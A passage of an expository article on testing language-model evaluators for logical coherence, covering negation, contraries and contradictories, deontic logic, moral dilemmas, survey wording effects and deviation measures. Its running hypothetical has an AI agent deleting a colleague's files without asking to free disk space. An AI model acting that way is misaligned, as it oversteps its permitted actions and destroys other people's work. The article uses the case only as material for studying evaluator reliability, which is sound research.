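# Logical coherence checks on language-model evaluators: negation, complements and monotonicity

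## Testing an evaluator against itself when no answer key exists

A coherence check finds mistakes in a language model's judgments without an answer key. The tester asks the model several related questions and checks whether the answers can all be correct at once. If the model calls an action wrong in one answer and permissible in another, the tester knows that at least one answer is mistaken without having to settle the ethics of the action.

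Developers use language models as *evaluators*, prompting them to judge the replies of other models, the conduct of AI agents and sometimes their own work. Suppose an AI agent, which is a language model that can run commands on a computer, deletes a colleague's files without asking, to free disk space. An evaluator receives this description and a question such as "Was it wrong for the agent to delete the files?" Many people would probably say that the agent should have asked. But the description omits details such as whether the files mattered and whether copies existed, so it is not obvious which answer to mark the evaluator against.

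### What an evaluator returns

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) writes a judge model as a function, R = J(C₁, ..., Cₙ), where J is the model, each C is something to judge and R is the result. Many evaluators compare two candidates and pick the better one (n = 2). Judging the deleted files involves only one action, so n = 1.

A *dedicated classifier* does a similar job, but developers have trained it only to assign labels, such as "violation" or "harmful". *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI companions, uses both classifiers and prompted general models. It prompts general models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, without examples, and it separately trains Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, on 16,846 examples to tell safe content from 13 categories of unsafe content. The two approaches overlap, since the study also gives one of its safety classifiers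 the same prompt as the general models. The difference still matters for testing, because a tester can ask an evaluator whether the deletion was wrong and then whether it was acceptable. A classifier with fixed labels can't be asked the second question, so the tester can only change the case and see whether the label changes. Specialised training also doesn't guarantee sensible labels. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Llama Guard labelled 45% of completely empty replies unsafe because it relied on the harmful intent of the user's request.

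An evaluator's output can be a verdict in words ("wrong", "permissible", "yes"), a numerical score, or the probability of an answer token. Score scales vary. *UQLM* (2025), a software package for estimating how far to trust model answers, offers two-valued, three-valued, five-point and continuous scales, all running from 0 to 1. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that the model produces at each step, and before each step the model assigns a probability to every possible token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probability of all the tokens that would express "yes", does the same for "no", and computes

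p(yes) = P(yes tokens) / [P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens)].

If the "yes" tokens hold 0.6 of the probability and the "no" tokens hold 0.2, p(yes) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A written verdict records only "yes" or "no", so if the model writes its more likely answer, p(yes) values of 0.55 and 0.99 both become "yes".

The three forms are not interchangeable. The formula ignores any probability on tokens other than "yes" and "no", so a model that was about to write "Let me think", and gave "yes" 0.006 and "no" 0.002, still gets a p(yes) of 0.75. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often the most likely first token is not a verdict when small open models compare two replies. This happened on 12% to 49% of pairs for three Qwen3 models, and on under 3% for two models from other developers. Reading a verdict from the first-token probabilities anyway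 nearly always favoured the reply shown first. On 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the replies reversed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, against 47.5% when the model wrote out its answer. Accuracy hardly changed in most conditions, so people using the judge may never notice the problem, but an audit that forces verdicts this way will greatly overstate how often reply order changes the judge's answer.

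Token probabilities remain unreliable even when the model reasons first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that the model has already stated its answer in prose before it produces the verdict token, which only repeats that answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that verdicts can also diverge from scores, with judges often picking a winner between two replies even though their own average scores showed little difference in quality. A coherence result for one model and one form of output therefore may not hold for another.

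### Why moral verdicts lack an answer key

Researchers usually test an evaluator by comparing its answers with labels from people, but people often disagree about the labels for moral verdicts. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) sorted 105 stories before running any model, using published ratings of wrongness and the design of the stories. It counted 26 as acceptable, 33 as violations of a moral norm and 46 as contested, meaning they had no agreed answer.

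Court rulings also lack an answer key. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point to the existence of appeal courts, and note that when a judge jails a suspect, no one learns whether that person would have offended again on release. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They hold that "correctness" is undefined in normative judgment. On that view, neither more labelling nor more time would supply an answer key.

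### The form of a coherence check

Fluri and colleagues give the general form. Suppose that some questions x₁, x₂, ... stand in a relation P, which a person can verify by reading them. Suppose also that whenever P holds of the questions, the correct answers must stand in a relation Q. Write f(x) for the model's answer to x. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, ...) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), ...).

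Correct answers satisfy Q, so if the model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the check does not show which. Suppose that before the 2026 football World Cup a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team must get through the group stage to win, so the second number should have been at least as high as the first. The 50% may have been too high, the 40% too low, or both.

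A set of answers that breaks the relation is a *violation*, and counting violations gives a minimum error rate. If the questions come in separate pairs and 30% of the pairs contain a violation, then at least 15% of all the answers are wrong, because each violation includes at least one wrong answer. The method can find errors even in very strong systems. Fluri and colleagues tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far above human level, so people cannot grade its evaluation of a single position. But rotating or mirroring the board does not change the value of a position without pawns or castling. In 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. They also found a language model that sometimes granted bail only after they had made the suspect's criminal record worse.

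Passing a check establishes much less than failing one. An evaluator that condemned every action would be useless, yet it would never contradict itself about the deleted files. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a milder real case, in which training roughly halved how often a model's moral verdicts flipped when the options changed order but barely changed its tendency to side with whoever told the story.

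Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists but is unknown. Someone who thinks moral correctness is undefined won't accept that assumption, but a weaker form of the argument still holds. If an evaluator's answers violate the rule being tested, at least one of them is wrong by any moral standard that satisfies the rule, even if no standard is the true one.

The idea is older than language models. Software engineers call it *metamorphic testing*, and *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose output is hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is difficult to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a, so one can run the program in both directions and compare the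 results. Engineers call a way of telling right output from wrong a "test oracle", and the lack of one the "oracle problem". According to *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026), metamorphic testing is attractive because someone can write a rule once and use it for any number of automatically generated tests without labels.

### Rules that usually hold, and the noise floor

In ordinary software the rules can be exact. For example, squaring x and squaring −x must give the same number, so a false alarm would mean the tester had written the rule wrongly. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes rules for natural language as closer to guidelines. Swapping a word for its synonym usually leaves the right answer unchanged, but a film review that uses "superb" may really be more positive than one that uses "great".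 The researchers applied 36 rules to three language models in about 560,000 tests, and 18% of the tests broke a rule. They examined a sample of more than 900 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was rewriting that changed the text too much or too little.

Fluri and colleagues mainly use rules that always hold, and accept that they will find fewer errors. A looser rule flags more possible errors, but a person must then check them. The two kinds of rule are easy to confuse in moral language. An evaluator that agrees that the agent should delete the files must deny that the agent should not delete them. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) notes that the converse fails, because the two statements are contraries (both can be false) rather than contradictories (exactly one is true).

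An evaluator can break even an exact rule by chance, because language models are partly random and may answer the same question differently on another run. The rate at which an evaluator disagrees with itself on identical questions is its *noise floor*. Suppose an evaluator calls the deletion wrong nine times in ten. Two separate runs of the same question will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the tester rewords the question and 18% of the answers conflict, the rewording probably had no effect. The conflicting answers still contain errors, and a model that produces many of them is a poor choice for high-stakes decisions, but the cause is randomness rather than wording, so the remedy would be different.

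Setting the temperature to zero, so that a model always picks its most likely token, does not stop an evaluator from changing its verdict on identical input. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical comparisons of replies, with the temperature at zero and the model version fixed. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. The flips were concentrated in close calls. On comparisons where the main judge's verdict varied at all, it flipped about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects that the cause is the way cloud servers process many requests together, but did not isolate it. Because flip rates differ this much, a tester has to measure the noise floor for the same evaluator on the same cases rather than use a figure from another study.

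Repeating a test without changing it shows how much of an evaluator's inconsistency is random. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small edits to a dilemma, such as a different location or one sentence fewer, changed 7.5% of verdicts. But the models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of dilemmas with no edits at all, so the edits may not have caused those changes. In their forecasting experiments, Fluri and colleagues asked the exact same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large disagreements between paraphrases. Cho and colleagues repeated the 99,099 tests that had failed until each had run ten times; 28% failed every time and 62% failed in most runs. For judges that compare two replies, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) shows the judge two identical replies and counts how often it prefers one.

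### Three checks on the deleted files

All of this applies to the agent that deleted a colleague's files. The table gives one set of questions for each of three checks.

| Check | What the tester asks | Coherent answers | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite wordings | "Was it wrong for the agent to delete the files?" and "Was it acceptable for the agent to delete the files?" | One "yes" and one "no" | "Yes" to both, or "no" to both |
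| A worse harm | "Was it wrong?", once where the colleague has a copy of the files, and once where there is no copy and a year's work is gone | The same verdict on both, or "wrong" only where the work is gone | "Wrong" where a copy exists, "not wrong" where the work is gone |
| Restatement | "Was it wrong?", once about the original description, and once about this one: "To make room on a disk, an AI agent erased files that belonged to a colleague. It had not requested permission." | The same verdict on both | Different verdicts |

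Asking whether something was wrong and whether it was acceptable tests an evaluator's coherence only if "acceptable" means exactly "not wrong". In that case, an evaluator that gives a probability of 0.8 to "yes, it was wrong" should give 0.2 to "yes, it was acceptable".

The worse-harm check tests *monotonicity*, the requirement that making a harm worse, with all else equal, never makes the verdict more lenient. The two versions may receive the same severity rating, since someone could think the wrong lies entirely in not asking. To keep all else equal, both versions should say that the agent never looked for a copy. If it had looked in only one, the stories would differ in the agent's carelessness as well as in the damage.

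A *restatement* is a new description of the same case that changes no morally relevant fact. Here Q requires only that the verdicts match, but P is harder to establish. For example, a critic might object that "erased" sounds more final than "deleted", and that a reader could reasonably infer that recovery was impossible.

The tester should also repeat the original question word for word, perhaps ten times. Suppose an evaluator returns "wrong" in six runs and "not wrong" in four, and neither the wording nor the size of the harm affects its answers. It would still fail the opposite-wordings and restatement checks about 48% of the time, and the worse-harm check about 24% of the time.

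## Which opposite statements must receive opposite verdicts

The opposite-wordings check records a violation when an evaluator answers "no" to both "Was it wrong?" and "Was it acceptable?" This is fair only if the two underlying statements cannot both be false. Only some pairs of moral opposites meet that condition, and they are easy to confuse with the others because people use "negation" for three different operations.

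### Denying the verdict, swapping the term, negating the act

Logicians classify pairs of statements by whether both can be true and whether both can be false. Exactly one of two contradictories is true, as with "Every file was a leftover" and "Some file was not a leftover". Contraries can both be false but not both true. For example, "Every file was a leftover" and "No file was a leftover" are both false if half the files were leftovers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* also lists subcontraries, which can both be true but not both false.

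The table applies the three operations to the statement "It was wrong for the agent to delete the files."

| Operation | Result | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Denying the verdict | "It was not wrong for the agent to delete the files." | Contradictories |
| Swapping in an opposite term | "It was acceptable (or right, or good) for the agent to delete the files." | Depends on the term |
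| Negating the act | "It was wrong for the agent not to delete the files." | Contraries, unless genuine moral dilemmas exist |

Denying the verdict always produces a statement that is true exactly when the original is false, so it gives the safest check. But the check is narrow because it mostly tests whether the evaluator responds to the word "not".

Replacing a term with its opposite tests more than adding "not", but each pair of terms needs its own argument that the verdicts must be opposite. "Permissible" and "impermissible" are contradictories by construction. "Good" and "bad" are only contraries, since an act can be neither. "Acceptable" is the contradictory of "wrong" only if it means "not wrong", which a tester can ensure by defining it that way in the prompt.

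Negating the act in "Deleting the files was wrong" produces "Not deleting the files was wrong", which judges a different option. If both options were permissible, both statements are false, and an evaluator can correctly reject both.

In English, it is easy to negate the act by accident when you mean to negate the obligation. "The agent should not delete the files" normally means that the agent has a duty to refrain. The denial of "The agent should delete the files" is "It is not the case that the agent should delete the files", which is also true if the agent is free to choose. "May not" is even easier to misread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, in an example about lighting a candle, that "may not" stands for "is permitted not to", because most people would hear a prohibition.

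Negating the act can mean two things. The same entry distinguishes "Jane ought not to light the candle" from "Jane ought to bring it about that the candle is not lit". On most accounts the second is a stronger demand, because it also requires her to stop other people from lighting it. Similarly, an evaluator can consistently accept that the agent should not delete the files and reject the claim that it should stop everyone else from deleting them.

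### The deontic scheme and its totals

Deontic logic is the study of reasoning with terms such as "obligatory" and "permissible". Its traditional scheme, which goes back at least to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, takes one of these terms as basic and defines the others from it. Write O(X) for "X is obligatory", ¬ for "not", and ¬X for leaving X undone. Then:

- X is *forbidden* if O(¬X), meaning that there is a duty not to do it.
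- X is *permissible* if ¬O(¬X), meaning that there is no duty not to do it.
- X is *omissible* if ¬O(X), meaning that there is no duty to do it.
- X is *optional* if ¬O(X) and ¬O(¬X), meaning that there is no duty either way.

Every act is then obligatory, optional or forbidden. At least one of the three must apply as a matter of logic, because "optional" means neither obligatory nor forbidden. To ensure that only one applies, the scheme must also assume that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this assumption is equivalent to the claim that every act falls into exactly one class, given the definitions and the rule that logically equivalent statements can replace each other.

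The scheme determines what an evaluator's probabilities should add up to. Suppose the evaluator has to judge the agent's plan to delete the colleague's files before the agent acts. The shared disk is nearly full, other people's work will stop when it fills, and the files look like leftovers. The evaluator gives probabilities of a = 0.2 that deleting the files is obligatory, b = 0.5 that it is optional and c = 0.3 that it is forbidden, with a + b + c = 1.

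Deleting the files is permissible if it is obligatory or optional, so "deleting is permissible" should get a + b = 0.7. Leaving them is permissible if deleting them is optional or forbidden, so "leaving is permissible" should get b + c = 0.8. If "should" means "has a duty to", then "should delete" gets 0.2 and "should not delete" gets 0.3.

| Pair of statements | Relation | Coherent total | In the example |
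|---|---|---|---|
| "X is forbidden" and "X is permissible" | Contradictories | c + (a + b) = 1 | 1 |
| "X is obligatory" and "not doing X is permissible" | Contradictories | a + (b + c) = 1 | 1 |
| "should X" and "should not X" | Contraries | a + c = 1 − b | 0.5 |
| "X is permissible" and "not doing X is permissible" | Subcontraries | (a + b) + (b + c) = 1 + b | 1.5 |

The total for a pair of contradictories is called the *complement sum* and should always be 1. The other two totals depend on b, the probability that the act is optional. A tester who expected "should" and "should not" to total 1 would report an error of 0.5 for this evaluator, even though its probabilities are consistent.

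Contraries and subcontraries still allow a looser check. The scores for "should X" and "should not X", which are contraries, can total at most 1. The scores for "doing X is permissible" and "not doing X is permissible", which are subcontraries, must total at least 1. Whatever is obligatory is also permissible, so an evaluator that gives 0.6 to "deleting the files is obligatory" and 0.5 to "deleting the files is permissible" has made a mistake.

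Yes-or-no answers work the same way. Answering "yes" to both "Should the agent delete the files?" and "Should the agent not delete them?" violates the no-conflict rule, but "no" to both is the right answer for an evaluator that considers the deletion optional. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, which uses "should" pairs of this kind, acknowledges that "no" to both can be consistent, but found an explicit judgment of permissibility in only one of 198 hand-labelled replies.

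### "Should", acts beyond duty, and "neither right nor wrong"

The calculation above treated "should" as expressing duty, which is often too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend". This is sensible advice, but it contradicts itself if "ought" means "obligatory" and "can" means "permissible". The entry concludes that "can" pairs with "must", while "ought" is weaker, and that both ethicists and logicians have largely overlooked this.

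The weaker reading of "should" changes the totals even when the case stays the same. Suppose the 0.5 for "optional" divides into 0.3 that deleting the files is better but not a duty, 0.1 that leaving them is better but not a duty, and 0.1 that it makes no difference. "Should delete" now gets 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and "should not delete" gets 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so their total rises from 0.5 to 0.9. "Should delete" and "leaving the files is permissible" were contradictories when "should" meant duty, but now they total 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. "Forbidden" and "permissible" still total 1. A tester who wants exact totals should therefore ask what is "required" or "forbidden" and avoid "should".

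The three classes also describe acts beyond duty poorly. Suppose a disk fault destroys the colleague's files and the agent, which had nothing to do with it, spends the night rebuilding them. The scheme correctly classes this as optional. Older writers often labelled the optional class "indifferent", but rebuilding the files is not a matter of indifference. The scheme cannot distinguish indifferent acts from optional acts like this one, or identify the least one could acceptably do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a richer system that does both, with twelve classes instead of three. A later extension that adds praise and blame has eighty-four.

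These refinements subdivide the optional class, so they don't change the complement sum for "forbidden" and "permissible". They do cause problems for testers who choose opposites by intuition. "Praiseworthy" and "wrong" sound like opposites, but an ordinary act such as renaming a folder is neither.

"Right" is harder because it has two common meanings. If a right act is any act that is not wrong, "right" and "wrong" are contradictories. If "the right thing to do" means the one thing that morality requires, they are contraries, and every optional act is neither right nor wrong. An evaluator that replies "neither" about the deletion may be using the stricter meaning, but the reply does not show which meaning it is using.

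*Same Judgment, Different Yes*, which uses "wrong" and "right" as one of its pairs, has a second model decide whether each reply asserts the statement, asserts the opposite, takes both sides or adds conditions, or takes no position. Only the first two kinds count towards the scores. This avoids treating "neither" as a contradiction, but the scores then describe only the cases where the model took a side. If a test accepts only "yes" or "no", an evaluator that means "neither" may answer "no" both times and be marked as contradicting itself.

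"Neither" can also mean that the rules don't cover the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a legal system that has not yet decided whether a website may store people's search data. "The law permits it" and "The law forbids it" are then both false, if each means that the law explicitly settles the matter. Similarly, an evaluator working from a written policy that doesn't address a deletion can correctly answer "no" to both "Does the policy permit the deletion?" and "Does the policy forbid the deletion?" But exactly one of "The policy forbids the deletion" and "The policy does not forbid the deletion" is true, even when the policy doesn't address it.

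Some philosophers go further and hold that moral statements are never true or false, so "contradictory" and "contrary" do not strictly apply to them. The usual response is to distinguish making a rule from reporting one. A traffic officer who tells a driver "You may park here for an hour" may be creating a permission, while a passer-by who says the same words is describing one and can be mistaken. Most checks can treat the evaluator as reporting what a moral standard or policy requires or permits, and such reports can contradict each other even if the standard itself is neither true nor false.

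### Questions about acts that never happened

Evaluators sometimes judge long records of an agent's work, and a tester who writes questions in bulk may ask about an act that is not in the record. Suppose the agent deleted nothing, and the tester asks "Were all the agent's deletions wrong?" and "Were all the agent's deletions acceptable?"

The answer depends on an old dispute about whether "Every S is P" is true when there are no S's. On the traditional reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Aristotle, the statement is false, so the coherent answer to both questions is "no". In modern logic textbooks, it means "If anything is an S, it is P", which is true when there are no S's, so the coherent answer to both is "yes". On either reading, a check that expected one "yes" and one "no" would wrongly record a violation.

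Negating the whole statement still reverses the verdict when the agent deleted nothing. "Not all of the agent's deletions were wrong" is then true on the traditional reading and false on the modern one, the opposite of the original statement in both cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* explains more generally that contradictories keep their relation without the assumption that the things under discussion exist, while contraries and subcontraries do not.

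The step from "not wrong" to "acceptable" fails when there is no act to judge. Medieval logicians used a principle called obversion to turn "No S is P" into "Every S is non-P". In the fourteenth century, John Buridan pointed out that this step is invalid when there may be no S's. If an agent deleted nothing, "None of the agent's deletions was wrong" is true, but "All of the agent's deletions were acceptable" is false on the traditional reading. Checking that the act is in the record before asking about it avoids this problem.

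### Moral dilemmas

Under the no-conflict rule, no act is both obligatory and forbidden. Many philosophers reject this rule because they believe in genuine moral dilemmas, in which a person has two duties and can fulfill either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. If they are right, an evaluator that answers "yes" to both "should X" and "should not X" may be correct.

The condition about overriding excludes easy conflicts. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers someone who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. Returning it would keep a promise, but protecting people from harm clearly matters more. Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France faces a harder choice, between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who has no other comfort. The hardest case is in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a concentration-camp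 guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children will be killed and says that both will die if she refuses.

Those who believe moral dilemmas exist rely heavily on Sophie's case because her two duties come from the same rule, applied to two children, and a rule cannot override itself. The student's duty to his country, by contrast, might outweigh his duty to his mother, or the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, opponents answer that Sophie's real duty is to save one child or the other. Most people think the same way about a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, and don't say that she does wrong whichever one she saves.

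Supporters also point out that Sophie will feel terrible guilt whatever she does, and that we would think something was wrong with her if she didn't. If guilt is only appropriate after wrongdoing, she does wrong either way. Opponents reply that the appropriate feeling may be regret, which doesn't imply wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain intensely and still be sure that she acted rightly. Insisting that Sophie should feel guilt and not just regret assumes that she has done wrong, which is the point in dispute.

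Opponents have two formal arguments of their own, both of which start from a person who ought to do A, ought to do B, and cannot do both.

The first argument uses the principle that a duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever it requires. The person cannot do both A and B, so doing B requires not doing A. The duty to do B is therefore also a duty not to do A. Since the person also has a duty to do A, A is both obligatory and forbidden, which violates the no-conflict rule.

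The second argument uses two different principles. The first is that someone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both, and the second is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. When A and B can't both be done, the first principle implies a duty to do both, which the second rules out.

Supporters have to reject at least one principle in each argument, preferably for reasons unrelated to dilemmas. They can cite the Good Samaritan paradox against the first argument. Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. Helping a robbed man requires that someone robbed him, so the principle seems to imply that Smith ought to have been robbed, which is absurd. Some logicians therefore reject the principle, while others keep it because they think the duty to help is conditional on the robbery. Bernard Williams opposed the second argument by denying that separate duties add up to a joint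 one, and others have denied that "ought" implies "can".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the first argument stronger because its principles look more like truths about the meaning of "ought", although most of the debate has been about the second. Logicians who reject the no-conflict rule itself have had to build weaker systems, because in standard deontic logic a single act that is both obligatory and forbidden makes every act obligatory.

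Believers in moral dilemmas and their opponents disagree about whether "X is obligatory" and "not doing X is obligatory" are contraries, but they agree that the two statements aren't contradictories. The contradictory of "He ought to enlist" is "It is not the case that he ought to enlist", and someone who believes in dilemmas has no more reason than anyone else to accept both.

The total can exceed 1 if an act can be both obligatory and forbidden. Give this fourth class of act probability d, so that a + b + c + d = 1. "Should X" then has probability a + d and "should not X" has probability c + d, for a total of 1 − b + d. If the evaluator is certain that the student faces a genuine dilemma, d is 1 and the total is 2, compared with at most 1 under the traditional scheme.

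Genuine moral conflicts make even "forbidden" and "permissible" slightly less reliable as opposites. The no-conflict rule follows from two others, that whatever is obligatory is permissible and that "permissible" means "not forbidden", so anyone who accepts genuine conflicts has to give up one of these. *Moral Dilemmas*, an Encyclopedia.com article, describes a view on which an act is not permitted if it violates a duty that nothing overrides. On that view, neither of Sophie's options is permissible, "permissible" can still mean "not forbidden", and the complement sum stays at 1. Someone could instead keep the rule that obligatory acts are permissible. An act in a dilemma would then be both permissible and forbidden, and the sum could exceed 1. Only the plain denial, "not forbidden", is the opposite of "forbidden" on all these views.

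Most apparent conflicts between duties are like the borrowed weapon, so the problem is smaller in practice than the philosophy suggests. The philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished duties that count for something from duties that hold all things considered. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and whose child then starts choking has both duties in the first sense but only the duty to the child in the second. So if a tester asks whether the agent "has a duty" to keep the files and whether it "has a duty" to free the disk, two "yes" answers don't contradict each other, whatever one thinks about moral dilemmas. Adding "all things considered" to the questions removes most such cases, and a tester can set aside the few that resemble Sophie's.

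### Forbidding and not allowing

People don't treat "forbid" and "allow" as contradictories either, and survey researchers have known this since 1941. In an experiment, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. As Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* recounts, far more people said "no" to allowing the speeches than said "yes" to forbidding them. Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious.

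A 1976 version was about speeches in favour of communism. According to Runestone Academy, which publishes online textbooks, 161 of the 409 people who got the "forbid" question (39%) were in favour of forbidding the speeches. Of the 432 who got the "allow" question, 189 (44%) were in favour of allowing them, so 56% were not. If people had treated the two questions as exact opposites, the 39% and the 56% should have been about equal.

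In *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), Hippler and Schwarz proposed that the gap comes from indifferent respondents, who support neither forbidding nor allowing and so say "no" to whichever question they get. They sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 720 adults in a West German industrial city, 87% of whom replied, and the results were consistent with this explanation.

On that account, the indifferent respondents have not contradicted themselves. Even if forbidding and allowing are the only two options, the questions ask what the country *should* do, and "should forbid" and "should allow" are contraries for the same reason as "should delete" and "should not delete". Someone who thinks the government could reasonably do either can say "no" to both. Macmillan's remark that "no" to allowing should be the same as "yes" to forbidding is therefore logically mistaken. If everyone in the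 1976 survey had been coherent and the two groups had been alike, about 17% would have held this middle position. The survey cannot confirm that figure, because each person answered only one question.

In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999), the Dutch linguist Bregje Holleman asked whether the asymmetry arises because the wording changes the attitude that people call to mind or only how they fit it to the available answers. The evidence favoured the second explanation, according to Holleman's *The Meanings of ‘Yes’ and ‘No’* (2006). People with similar attitudes express them differently depending on whether the verb is "forbid" or "allow", and both questions are equally valid measures of the attitude.

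The leading explanation at the time was that "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" both sound extreme, so people with moderate views answer "no" to either question. Holleman tested this in ten experiments and found that it explains only part of the effect. The rest arises because answers to "allow" questions have less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions. For example, "No, don't allow it" might mean that the government should ban the speeches, or only that it should not endorse them. People who choose the same answer may therefore mean different things by it, and Holleman found that "allow" questions are the less uniform measure.

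If an evaluator's answers to "Should the company forbid this?" and "Should the company allow this?" total 0.83, it may be indifferent, like the survey respondents, or it may be biased toward answering "no". A tester can try to distinguish these explanations by adding a third answer, "either would be acceptable". If the missing 0.17 reflects real indifference, most of it should move to that answer.

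## Measuring how far two opposite verdicts miss a coherent total

When two questions are exact opposites, an evaluator's probabilities of answering "yes" to each should add up to 1. Return to the agent that deleted a colleague's files. Let p be the probability that the evaluator answers "yes" to "Was it wrong?", and r the probability that it answers "yes" to "Was it acceptable?", where the prompt defines "acceptable" as "not wrong". The *signed deviation* is

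p + r − 1

and the *absolute deviation* is the same number without its sign, |p + r − 1|. If p is 0.70 and r is 0.10, the signed deviation is −0.20 and the absolute deviation is 0.20.

A negative deviation means that the evaluator answers "no" too often across the two questions, and a positive one means that it answers "yes" too often. The choice between signed and absolute deviation matters most when a tester averages over many cases. If the deviation is +0.20 on half the cases and −0.20 on the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 0.20. The evaluator is incoherent, but it does not favor either answer overall. Fluri and colleagues use the absolute deviation for their forecasting questions and call a violation strong if it exceeds 0.2.

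Equal deviations are not always equally serious. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) gives the example of a forecaster that answers 0.5 and 0.6 to one pair of opposite questions, and 0.89 and 0.01 to another. Both totals are 0.1 away from 1, but in the second pair, one answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the other implies 1%. The paper argues for measures that treat the second pair as worse, such as the profit a trader could make by betting against both forecasts. If an evaluator's verdict triggers an action, the first pair may be more serious, because a small shift near 0.5 can reverse the verdict.

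### Judgment and habit

An evaluator that tends to say "no" whatever the question will have a low p and a low r. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* uses this fact to separate an evaluator's view of a case from its way of answering. The first step is to express both answers as support for one statement, such as "It was wrong". The first question gives p directly. In the second question, "no" means "wrong", so the support is 1 − r. The *judgment* s is the average of these two numbers, and the *habit* b is half the difference between them:

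s = (p + 1 − r) / 2

b = (p + r − 1) / 2

The signed deviation is therefore 2b. Solving for p and r gives p = s + b and r = (1 − s) + b. The evaluator answers as if its support were s for "wrong" and 1 − s for "acceptable", with b added to its chance of saying "yes" each time.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses b for the whole difference rather than half of it, so a habit of −0.10 on the scale used here would be −0.20 there.

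The split is only arithmetic, so any p and r will produce an s and a b. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* calls it "operational" and does not claim that it isolates pure judgment and pure bias. If b is −0.10 on one case, the evaluator may have a habit of saying "no", or it may have read "acceptable" as "admirable" in that one story. Calling it a habit is justified only if b is similar across unrelated cases. Even a similar b across cases can have several causes, since a model might avoid the word "no", favour whichever option the prompt lists first, or prefer to affirm things.

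A b of zero can also mislead. Suppose an evaluator says "yes" half the time, whichever question it is asked. Then p and r are both 0.5, the total is exactly 1, and the evaluator passes. The problem is visible in s, because any evaluator that answers both questions identically has an s of 0.5 on every case, including cases that nobody disputes. A tester should therefore check that s varies sensibly between cases before interpreting b.

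### When the habit reverses the verdict

Suppose the evaluator judges two versions of the deletion, one where a year's work is gone and one where the colleague has a copy.

| Case | p | r | s | b | Support for "wrong" under each wording | More likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.70 and 0.90 | "Yes, wrong" and "no, not acceptable" |
| Copy exists | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.45 and 0.65 | "No, not wrong" and "no, not acceptable" |

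The deviation is −0.20 in both rows, but only the second verdict depends on the wording. Support for "wrong" is s + b under the first question and s − b under the second. The verdict flips if 0.5 lies between these two numbers, which happens when

|b| > |s − 0.5|.

With no copy, s is 0.30 away from 0.5, so a habit of 0.10 is too small to matter, but with a copy s is only 0.05 away.

A flip rate therefore depends on the cases as well as the evaluator. If 10 of 100 cases are like the second row and the rest are like the first, this evaluator flips on 10% of them. If 60 are like the second row, it flips on 60%, even though its bias is the same. When one study reports a flip rate of 10% and another reports 60%, the models may be equally biased and the second study's stories may be harder.

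Averaging b instead of counting flips only partly solves this. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so |b| can't be larger than s or 1 − s, whichever is smaller. If an evaluator is certain an act was wrong, b must be 0, even if the evaluator has a habit that would show up in less certain cases. Huang found the same pattern in twenty moral dilemmas, where the two wordings agreed when a model's stance was firm and split widely, usually in a consistent direction, when it was nearly undecided.

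To separate the bias from the choice of dilemmas, Huang fits a curve,

probability = σ((θ ± m) / w),

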